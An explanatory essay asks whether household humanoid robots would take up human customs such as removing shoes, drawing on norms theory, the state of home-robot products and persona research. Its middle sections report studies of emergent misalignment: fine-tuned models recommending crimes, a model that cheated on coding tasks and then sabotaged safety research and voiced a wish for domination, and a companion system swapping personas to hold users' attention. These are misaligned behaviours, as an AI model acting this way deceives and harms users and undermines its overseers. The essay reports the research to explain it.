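# Whether AI systems would adopt human customs as humanoid robots enter households

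## Household humanoids, and what adopting a custom would mean

A household humanoid is a roughly human-shaped robot that does chores or keeps people company in a private home. Several companies take orders for them, and at least one has begun delivering them to buyers in China. Most of their software is shaped by text that people wrote, ratings that people gave to a model's answers, and recordings of people folding shirts and carrying cups. The robots would work among families that each have their own customs. Whether an AI system would take up those customs depends largely on what "take up" means, because a machine can match a custom without having anything that corresponds to people's reasons for keeping it.

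Removing shoes at the door is a convenient test case. People do this in most homes in Japan, Sweden or Turkey, while in many British and American homes they keep their shoes on. Families seldom write the rule down. A visitor learns it from the row of shoes beside the mat or the host's glance at his feet, and in time he learns the exceptions too, such as the plumber with paper covers over his boots or the grandmother with a bad hip. The custom would apply both to a humanoid's own shoes and to those of the visitors it lets in. NEO, the home robot of the Californian company 1X, comes with a knit suit and shoes, and *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) listed opening doors for guests among the things it would do from the first day.

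### Custom, convention and social norm

A custom is a pattern of behaviour that a group keeps up and passes on. The term is broad and does not specify why people follow a custom. Two philosophers gave explanations that most later writing on the subject uses.

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), began with coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one arrangement would work. For example, two flatmates who share a car could keep the keys on a hook or in a bowl, as long as both use the same place. If each flatmate gets one point when their choices match and nothing when they differ, there are two stable outcomes, hook and hook or bowl and bowl, since neither person gains by switching alone. The points favour neither outcome, so the flatmates usually follow precedent and use the hook because the keys were there yesterday.

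Lewis built his definition on cases like this. A regularity in how people act in a recurring situation is a convention of a population when five conditions hold for almost everyone in it. They conform to the regularity. They expect the others to conform. They have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. They prefer that any one more person conform, given that nearly everybody does. And there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would have wanted any one more person to follow if nearly everybody had followed it instead. All this must also be common knowledge, so that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary, since an alternative such as the bowl would have been just as good.

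Conventions largely enforce themselves, because anyone who breaks one loses by doing so. Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) better fits a custom like taking off wet boots in a cold hallway to protect someone else's carpet. On her definition, a rule for a type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough people know that the rule exists and applies there, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The "empirical expectation" is the belief that enough other people follow the rule. The "normative expectation" is the belief that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. Someone who lacks either belief no longer prefers to follow the rule. A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it. At a party, for example, everyone may be willing to take their shoes off but keep them on because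 the first ten guests did.

Taking off shoes at home can involve all of these. Someone who lives alone and takes her shoes off because she hates vacuuming doesn't need any belief about other people. Bicchieri reserves the word "custom" for shared habits of this independent kind, a narrower use than the one above. Which shelf the shoes go on is a convention, and the rule that guests ought to take them off is a social norm.

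To follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense, a robot would need some internal stand-in for beliefs about what its household does and expects, and its behaviour would have to depend on that stand-in. If the family dropped its no-shoes rule and started wearing shoes indoors, the robot would stop following the rule too. A robot that kept following it anyway would have something closer to a fixed habit.

### Four degrees of adoption

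The weakest degree is *reproducing* a custom, where the robot's behaviour matches the custom because the training material contained it. If engineers recorded their demonstrations in Korean apartments, where every demonstrator took off their shoes at the entrance, the robot might do the same at every entrance, including that of a Texas ranch house where the family wears boots indoors. It might also greet visitors with "shoes off, please" because its language model was trained on thousands of scenes in which a host says this. In Seoul this would look like good manners, though nothing about the particular household produced it.

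*Complying* with a custom is the second degree. The owner tells the robot that nobody wears shoes indoors and that visitors should be told, and the robot follows this instruction for as long as it is in force. If the family never mentions the rule, the robot does not follow it.

The third degree is *keeping a custom unprompted*, where the robot follows a custom without being told to. For example, its cameras show a row of shoes by the mat and residents in socks. When a visitor arrives in wet boots, the robot recognizes that the custom applies and asks him to take them off. This degree also involves judging when a custom doesn't apply. A robot that made a paramedic stop to untie her laces would be following the rule without understanding the custom.

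*Holding* a custom, the fourth degree, means treating it as binding. A robot that holds a custom of changing out of outdoor shoes would do so even when the house is empty, the cameras are off, its battery is low, and it needs those two minutes for the dishes. If the teenage son then walked through the kitchen in muddy trainers, the robot would treat that as a breach and object. Many people don't meet this standard. Plenty of guests go about in socks only while the host is looking, and Bicchieri's definition includes them because fear of disapproval is one of the motives she allows.

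Four robots, one at each degree, might behave identically at the door on an ordinary day, so telling them apart requires changing the circumstances. Moving a robot to a house with the opposite practice shows whether it is merely reproducing the custom. Leaving out the instruction separates a robot that complies from one that keeps the custom unprompted. Removing observers and making the custom harder to keep tests whether the robot holds it. The first and third degrees are the easiest to confuse, because a robot that recognises a no-shoes house also relies on things it learned in training, but a robot at the third degree adjusts its behaviour to the house it is in.

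Even the hardest of these tests may measure only conduct, and engineers could perhaps train a machine to object to muddy trainers without anything in it that deserves the word "binding". But people also judge whether neighbours really hold a norm mostly by whether they follow it when unobserved or when it puts them at a disadvantage, and by how they treat people who break it, and researchers can test for all of these.

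### What companies sell, and what they have delivered

NEO is the best documented home humanoid, and it shows how widely orders, promises and deliveries can differ. It is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026, and also offered a $499 monthly subscription with later delivery. The company planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to enter other markets from 2027.

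In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reported 10,000 bookings in the first five days, equal to the whole of the next year's production. Customers had so far paid only a refundable deposit of $200, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the robot.

1X's April post also answered the question it heard most from customers, which was where their robot was. The company wrote that some would get theirs in 2026 and others later, and that robots from its factory in Hayward, California, were going first to its own staff for testing at home. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* also reported that the factory's robots would go to internal testing before any customer deliveries. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, which reported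 that employees had been using a detached NEO head, a factory reject, to pick films on the television. SMARTmania also wrote that NEO had yet to reach its first American homes. These accounts suggest that at the start of December 2026, NEO had a long waiting list and was in the homes of 1X employees, and the company had a few weeks left to keep its promise of 2026 deliveries. None of them reports a NEO in a paying customer's home.

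The robot can do little on its own. 1X promised that from the first day it would answer the door, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. In the company's videos it also waters a plant, puts dishes away and carries a mug to the kitchen. The battery lasts four hours, and Merritt (2026) warned in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that the robot "still needs help". SMARTmania reports that at one of the first press trials, NEO took over a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold a single garment, and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements.

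When a chore is beyond NEO, the owner can book a session with a "1X Expert", an employee in the United States who sees the room through the cameras in the robot's head and controls its body remotely, which engineers call teleoperation. The expert can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and let them in by voice or phone, and the light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while a human is in control. 1X promises to blur the people in view, and The Robot Report also mentions "no go" zones that the robot never enters. During a session, any manners the robot shows, including how it treats a custom such as leaving shoes at the door, are those of an employee who may never have lived in a house like the owner's. The session also becomes training data, so the robot could repeat those manners later when no one is controlling it.

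Elsewhere, the clearest examples of deliveries are in China. PrimeBOT began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots in seven Chinese cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). On 8 November it announced that it had built its 10,000th, as reported in Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That is the company's count of robots built, and it doesn't show how many live with families. The founder of Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, expects commercial services to adopt robots sooner than households do.

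Most other household humanoids are still only promised. *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reported a forecast by the co-president of XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, that its Iron robot would reach homes in one to two years. Such dates slip easily. *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (Tesla Mag, 2026) noted that on 16 November XPeng expected mass production by the end of the year, but nine days later it said 2027, and that was for a robot meant for shops. Tesla aims to deliver its Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027. Figure, a Californian maker, has announced trials in homes. Realbotix (2026), which builds robots for companionship, education and wellness, takes $199 deposits on a full-body model priced at $59,950 and a tabletop model priced at $11,950. It plans a first run of 250 units for the second half of 2027.

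Humanoids are still rare in households. More than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research, according to a count by the research firm Counterpoint cited in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Experts cited in Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) think the first million robots could reach American kitchens and laundry rooms in the next 5 to 15 years. Nobody has yet watched a robot live with a family long enough to see which customs it picks up, so most of the evidence has to come from the models inside the robots.

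### How such a robot works

Household humanoids use two kinds of model. A language model, or a vision-language model that takes in images as well as text, holds the conversation and breaks a request such as "clear the table" into steps. An action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the arms and legs. The robots also run ordinary software, including a memory store. The language model is often the same technology that people use at a desk, which is why experiments on chatbots are relevant to robots. Abdullahi's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes NEO's AI as a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own, and Realbotix lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

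A language model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine what text it produces in response to a given input. Companies set the weights in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model works through an enormous body of mostly human writing and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If the text reads "She stepped into the hallway and took off her shoes", the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make "shoes" more probable in similar contexts. After trillions of adjustments, the weights contain a great deal of information about grammar, chemistry, and customs such as taking off shoes indoors, even though no engineer wrote a rule about shoes.

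A model that has only been pretrained can continue any text in any voice, which makes it a poor assistant. In *post-training*, the company trains the model further on chosen dialogues, people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and rewards for finishing tasks, until it behaves fairly consistently as a helpful assistant. This assistant is a *persona*, a character that the model simulates. According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training selects this persona from the many characters the model could already simulate after pretraining.

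After training, the weights normally stay the same while people use the model. Its information about a particular home comes through its *context*, the text and images it receives when it answers. The context includes the owner's request, the camera's view of the hall and any standing instructions from the manufacturer. Once the context is gone, the model retains nothing from it. To make up for this, the software can save notes from earlier conversations in a memory store and copy the relevant ones back into the context later. 1X advertises a memory of this general kind, which it says lets NEO recall past context and adapt its responses over time. A robot that "remembers" the shoe rule on Wednesday may therefore be running on the same weights as on Monday, with one more line of text in its context.

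Action models learn from recordings of movement. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest method, a person performs a task, often by controlling a robot remotely, while the system records what the cameras saw and what the person did. Training then adjusts the model until it outputs the same action in the same situation. Recordings are scarce, and companies are working to produce more. Hindustan Times describes a San Francisco startup, Asimov, that pays people to go through their working day covered in sensors, and a "data factory" in Shanghai where the manufacturer AgiBot has remote-controlled robots carry out tasks in purpose-built rooms.

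NEO's main action model, Redwood, controls walking and hand movements together. In January 2026 1X added a "world model", which it says lets the robot generate its own actions in many situations. The world model first generates a short video of how a task should look, then converts the video into movements. According to SMARTmania, it needs twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion. The model draws on a vast amount of internet video, so if people in those videos take their shoes off at the door, the video it generates may show the same.

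Software updates can carry what is learned in one home to the others. 1X says that NEO gains abilities with every update, and that each expert session helps improve the underlying model that all the robots use. Bernt Børnich, the company's founder, calls this a kind of social contract with the first buyers, although owners can refuse to share their data. What a robot seems to have learned from one family may therefore be stored in any of several places, and where it is stored determines which other robots get it and how long it lasts.

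| Where the shoe rule sits | How it gets there | Who gets it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the language model | Pretraining on writing about homes; post-training on chosen dialogues | Every robot with that model, until the company replaces it |
| Context | The owner mentions it, or the camera shows a row of shoes | This robot, for this exchange |
| Memory store | The software saves a note and later copies it into the context | This household, until somebody deletes the note or the software fails to retrieve it |
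| Weights of the action model | Demonstrators take off their shoes in the recordings | Every robot with that model, until the next update |
| Remote operator | The operator's own habits, or a request from the owner | This session, and possibly later models that learn from the recording |

A child has no equivalent of the bottom row, and the other rows are hard to separate in a child. People who expect robots to pick up a family's ways are usually thinking of the memory store, or of a future robot whose weights change at home, while those who expect robots to arrive with human customs are thinking of pretraining.

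People defend four answers to the question. One is that customs come with the training data, because a model that learns to predict what people write also learns their customs. Another is that a household could teach a robot its customs by correction and example, somewhat as it does with a child. More sceptical writers expect robots to follow customs when told to, but never to hold them as their own. The fourth answer is that robots would have their own norms and people would adapt to them.

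## The view that human customs come with the training data

People who hold this view expect a household robot to have human customs from the start, without a family having to teach it. The robot's assistant would be built on a model that learned to predict text in which people follow these customs or complain when others don't, such as novels where guests bring wine and take off their shoes, and advice forums where users complain about relatives who do neither.

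*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the fullest case for the general idea. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, published it in February 2026. The paper is about assistants that work in text and doesn't discuss household customs, but a human-like character would bring customs with it.

### A character learned from text

Marks and colleagues claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, modelled on the real people, fictional people and fictional robots in its training text. They claim that post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and that users of the finished product mostly interact with that character.

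A short story that a Claude model completed before any post-training illustrates the pretraining claim. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. To produce this, the model has to keep track of what Linda knows and what David wants. It also has to draw on the customs that the story depends on: former colleagues can ask each other for references, a flat refusal would be awkward, and faint praise is a deniable way of refusing.

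On this account, the model is distinct from the character it produces, as Shakespeare is from Hamlet. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, points out that we can sensibly discuss Hamlet's goals and beliefs although he isn't real. It also makes the strongest claim about defaults, which is that human-like behaviour comes out of the training without special effort and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. If that is right, a robot maker wouldn't have to add human customs, and might struggle to keep them out.

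Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the idea. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained on human text learns to model the people who wrote it, so that a prompt in effect picks out one of them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues added in 2023 that a model in conversation plays a role set by the prompt, and that this role-play explains much of its apparent pursuit of goals. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises both arguments. Also in 2022, a pseudonymous writer, janus, described pretrained models as "simulators". *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes the simulator as a weighted mixture of possible characters, but objects that the weights are far from even because post-training gives the Assistant a special place. For example, some post-trained models can recognise their own writing, while base models, which have had only pretraining, can't. Marks and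 colleagues differ from their forerunners mainly in treating post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is.

### What one habit implies about a character

According to Marks and colleagues, training on an example input and output makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond to that input that way. They describe this as updating probabilities. The model starts with many hypotheses about the Assistant, and each example raises the probability of those that predicted the output and lowers the probability of the rest.

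A calculation with invented numbers shows how much else a model can pick up when it is trained on one habit. Suppose a company trains a home assistant to answer requests with "Very good, madam", and the model starts with three hypotheses about the assistant's character: a friendly modern helper, an Edwardian butler and a joker who makes fun of formal manners.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of saying "Very good, madam" | Product | Probability after |
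|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern helper | 95% | 1% | 0.0095 | 27.5% |
| Edwardian butler | 4% | 60% | 0.0240 | 69.6% |
| Joker | 1% | 10% | 0.0010 | 2.9% |

By Bayes' rule, each entry in the last column is the corresponding product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.0345. A single example raises the butler's probability from 4% to about 70%, and a second would raise it to almost 99%.

When the company trains the Assistant to use a polite phrase, it can also make the Assistant more likely to follow a custom that never came up in the training, such as announcing visitors by title and surname. If the helper would do this 2% of the time, the butler 80% and the joker 30%, the training raises the chance that the Assistant does it from about 5% to 57%.

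Real training never does this calculation explicitly, but adjusts the weights a little at a time. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence to say that further training is nothing but an update of this kind, which is the strictest version of the analogy. The looser version still leads to the risky prediction that a narrow lesson should change behaviour in unrelated situations, and in the direction of a recognisable kind of person.

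### Insecure code, old bird names and recorder solos

The best known test of this view was accidental. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant, meaning that they trained a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about unrelated matters, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect mostly disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

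On the persona account, training a model to slip security holes into a stranger's program strengthens the hypotheses that its persona is malicious, a saboteur or a cynic, because a person who does this is probably one of those. Training it to write the same code for a class does not strengthen them, because the person writing that code is only a teacher.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The team also got the effect from reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score for each answer but no examples of the behaviour. Because a score carries very little information, they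 suspect that the broad bad character was already represented in the model and easy to find. Some of the retrained models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Two of their other results make the effect look less dramatic. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the damage from insecure code. Training on data that people had written naturally, rather than answers a model had produced on request, led to broad misalignment only if the new model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Recordings from a real household would be closer to the naturally written data.

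Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the course-material result into a method. In a toy experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell sharply. A narrower prompt describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. Follow-up experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used a "villainous and wicked advisor" prompt because it drew out more of the unwanted behaviour, and earlier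 work had linked prompts that do this to better protection.

The butler calculation shows why this would work. If the prompt asks for an imitation of a butler, the modern helper and the joker each say "Very good, madam" perhaps 90% of the time, and the real butler 95%. Since all three are about equally likely to say it, the phrase is little evidence for the real butler, whose probability stays near 4%.

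Even so, Tan and colleagues found that a later prompt as mild as "You write insecure code" could bring out the broad misbehaviour in a model that had been through the treatment, and they couldn't explain why.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own training. A Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a wish for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training removed those side effects. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises this research and adds that ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-like exchanges, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. A robot in a kitchen would mostly be acting on its own.

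Tan and colleagues studied something closer to household customs than security holes. They trained a model on harmless but unusual answers to questions about art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the model broadly misaligned, although the answers were less obviously connected to anything bad. Training on a matching set of popular tastes did not. The researchers think the model treated the unusual answers as a sign of ill will. If they are right, a company that trained a robot's weights on one family's eccentricities could change more than it meant to, whereas a note about the family in the robot's memory store would leave the weights unchanged.

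The closest result to a model picking up a whole set of customs comes from an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names. The model then answered other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. It said the United States had 38 states, which was true in the 1880s, although the training had not covered geography. Learning to name birds as a person of that period would also led it to say other things such a person would say.

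Descriptions can have this effect without demonstrations. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" replied in German when told to answer as Pangolin. What people write about home robots, including stories that portray them as perfect servants or murderers, could therefore influence how home robots behave. For that reason, Anthropic wants to add better role models than HAL 9000 to the training data.

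How far a habit spreads seems to follow some regularities. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often models showed a trained trait inside and outside the area of training. The two rates fell along a straight line across several model families after a probit transformation, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) relates the spread to how the character evoked by the training examples compares with the model's default character. It also cites a case reported by OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

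### A blazer and a red tie

In an experiment at Anthropic, a Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver his order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues give examples of similar errors. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". Marks and colleagues explain that the model draws on human characters when it fills in details about the Assistant.

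The blazer is a good example of an AI picking up a custom without the reason for it. People dress smartly for a first delivery to show respect for the customer, but Claude had no body. The anecdote is weak evidence, though, because any system that had absorbed enough human text would make human-sounding mistakes, whether or not it was simulating a stable character.

Evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. Researchers can split a network's activity into separate components, called features, and see which texts activate each. Marks and colleagues report that a feature active when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma is also active on stories about people facing one. They also describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity with the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. The same axis exists before post-training. *The Assistant Axis*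 (2026) found that conversations about feelings or about AI itself move a model away from that end, while coding and writing mostly leave it there. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotions from base models as well as from post-trained ones.

Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o for those that became more active after the bad-advice training, then turned each candidate up or down to test whether it caused misaligned answers. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the retrained versions. The feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data.

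Marks and colleagues caution that all such findings may reflect what is easiest to interpret. If features a model keeps from pretraining are easier to interpret than those it acquires later, researchers would find the inherited features and miss the others. A small share of features, under 1% in one analysis, appear only after post-training.

### The winter break

In December 2023 many users thought ChatGPT was following a human custom. It was giving shorter answers and declining tasks that it had done before. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, and wrote that the change "certainly isn't intentional". Some users proposed the "winter break hypothesis", which was that ChatGPT, which gets the current date in its context, might have learned from people's writing that they do less work in December.

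Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo by repeatedly sending the same programming request under two standing instructions, one giving the month as May and the other as December. Willison (2023) reports his results. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers in each group. The May answers were 5% longer on average, and by a t-test, which compares two averages, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was less than one in four million.

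The result did not hold up. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported an objection from Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. He used a test suited to such data and found no difference. A t-test usually tolerates some skew with 477 answers in each group, so his failure to reproduce the effect is the stronger objection. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* also reported his remark that the difference was too small for users to notice. A 5% reduction in length could hardly explain refusals anyway. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two months later that the model should now be "much less lazy". None of these accounts gives a confirmed cause.

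The hypothesis was reasonable if customs come with the training data, and it spread because it made a good story. Lynch's design is still useful because it changes one cue in the context and holds everything else fixed. A researcher could use the same design with a row of shoes beside a doormat as the cue.

### Tests from 2026

Several groups have since tried to find out whether the characters behind emergent misalignment come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features in four open models that grew stronger during misaligned training. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. The team then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for those that activated the same features most, and repeatedly found stories about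 villains and domination. This is the most direct evidence so far linking what people wrote to how an assistant behaves.

Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for the character in a model before any bad training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical text twice, describing the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious, and recorded how the internal activity differed. The difference was largely the same across four unrelated subjects. When he removed that pattern from the model's activity throughout the bad training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But removing the first pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than a persona. He also started with a post-trained model, so it is unclear whether the pattern dates from pretraining.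 In his runs, the course-material version of the insecure code misaligned the model at least as often as the plain version (4.5 to 8.0% of answers against 1.8 to 5.2%), so the contrast that started the discussion doesn't appear in every model.

A bigger difficulty is that there may not be one character at all. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful material and asked each version whether it was better described as a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, as a consistent villain might. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the well-behaved one, although they also gave harmful answers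 to most questions when the researchers kept the worst of ten answers. When the insecure-code version was shown its own most harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked them as its own only 14% of the time. The persona account didn't predict this result, though it can accommodate it, since a hypocritical character would behave the same way.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. After such training, models answering questionnaires in character gave more extreme ratings, and their answers varied more from one attempt to the next. Some of what looks like a new personality may be the model mixing its characters together.

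The most serious evidence against the idea that assistants are human-like by default comes from psychology. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability various models gave to the answers people chose. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But it has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

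This weakens the step from "trained on human text" to "behaves as people do". It doesn't refute the persona account, under which the Assistant need not be an average person. A well-read professional who avoids common errors of reasoning would also be a poor guide to what most people do. The experiments covered tasks such as recognising words and solving puzzles, and none concerned manners at home. Binz and colleagues also found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality and education barely improved its predictions of what that person would do. Telling a robot only that a family is Swedish may not help it predict what the family's members do either.

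### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. All of an assistant's purposeful behaviour might come from the character, or the model underneath might have aims of its own. The second possibility is often pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own, and could stop in a situation unlike its training. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own.

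They place a "router" between the two, a simple mechanism learned in post-training that switches characters. For example, a company might train an AI companion to keep its users engaged. The model might estimate how bored the user is and bring in a new personality whenever the estimate gets too high. No single personality would have the goal of holding the user's attention, but the system as a whole would act as though it did. Each character in a companion robot trained this way could keep a family's customs sincerely, but the robot could still replace that character when the family lost interest.

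An Anthropic experiment shows how hard it is to decide between these pictures. The researchers wrote a user message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a dice problem if a coin landed heads, or have to plan the poisoning of a city's water if it landed tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model write the rest. It continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many variants of the test, the pretrained version produced heads and tails at nearly equal rates. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's words. That might mean that the model itself has preferences, or that the character's traits affect everything the model writes, and Marks and colleagues accept that the result fits both explanations.

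Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether their account will last. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely by reinforcement learning became purposeful without any human text, so their purposefulness can't come from a character borrowed from it. The more an assistant is trained this way, the less reason there is to expect it to resemble a character from human writing. Companies did far more of this training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse, though they offer this only as an impression.

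In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) have since proved that part of the worry holds for the written reasoning that models produce before an answer. They define drift as the average divergence between human language and the model's output for the same prompt. It is zero if the two match and grows without limit as the probability the model gives to what people would write approaches zero. Training on examples limits drift because the examples are fixed, but training that rewards only a correct final answer sets no limit, because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward the model can reach. In small experiments, drift appeared mainly on tasks that the original model couldn't already solve.

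A proof that drift can be unlimited doesn't mean that it will be large, and strange reasoning doesn't imply strange manners. But the same logic applies to chores. If a company rewards a robot only for a loaded dishwasher, training gives the robot no incentive to keep a custom that slows the loading.

### How much adoption this would explain

This view predicts that models will reproduce human customs, and the bird names are the clearest example. It is also consistent with models complying with instructions, which is in character for a helpful assistant, but so is almost any other theory of how these models work.

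The view also gives a reason to expect robots to follow some customs without being told to. Guests in written scenes respond to their surroundings, so a row of shoes by the mat should make a considerate character more likely to take his own off. This can only work for customs that people have written about. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) concluded from small experiments that post-training chooses among characters but can't install values that the model didn't learn in pretraining. One family's custom of leaving the late grandfather's chair empty isn't in any training data. The robot might know that some families keep such a chair, but it would have to find out which chair this family leaves empty.

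Whether an assistant could hold a custom depends on which view of the model is correct. If the operating-system view is correct, the Assistant could be a character who keeps a promise when nobody is watching, and the robot would then keep it too. If the model is a shoggoth, it would have no reason to keep the promise once nobody was watching. Weckauff and colleagues' results suggest that asking the robot would be a poor way to find out.

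Marks and colleagues expect characters to survive post-training partly because companies train assistants to converse as a helpful person would, not to emit strange text that decodes into the motions of robotic arms. But a household robot also has an action model, which is trained to produce output much like that strange text. The robot could therefore ask a visitor in perfect Turkish to take off his shoes while still wearing its own on the carpet.

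## The view that a household could raise a robot, and the case against it

A robot could learn which chair a family leaves empty by showing a guest to it once and observing how everyone reacted. Children learn many of their family's customs in roughly this way, and several writers have proposed raising machines like children.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal goes back at least to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His reason was partly practical. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might produce a machine that could pass for an adult, if they never had to discard any work. It seemed quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it.

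Turing traced an adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth was simple, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. This would work like natural selection, but faster, because the experimenter could look for the cause of a weakness instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

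Turing suggested teaching the machine with signals of reward and punishment, which would make it more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. He noted that the machine wouldn't need feelings for this to work. Reinforcement learning still uses this principle. Turing tried this himself and taught a machine a few things, but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

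He also saw that such signals carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. Teaching household customs this way has the same problem. Suppose that whether a visitor should take off his shoes depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the shoes are wet, whether he is staying for dinner and whether he has a bad hip. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. A robot that could not generalise from one to another would need the family to judge each one. A spoken explanation such as "he's only here to read the meter" settles many of them at once.

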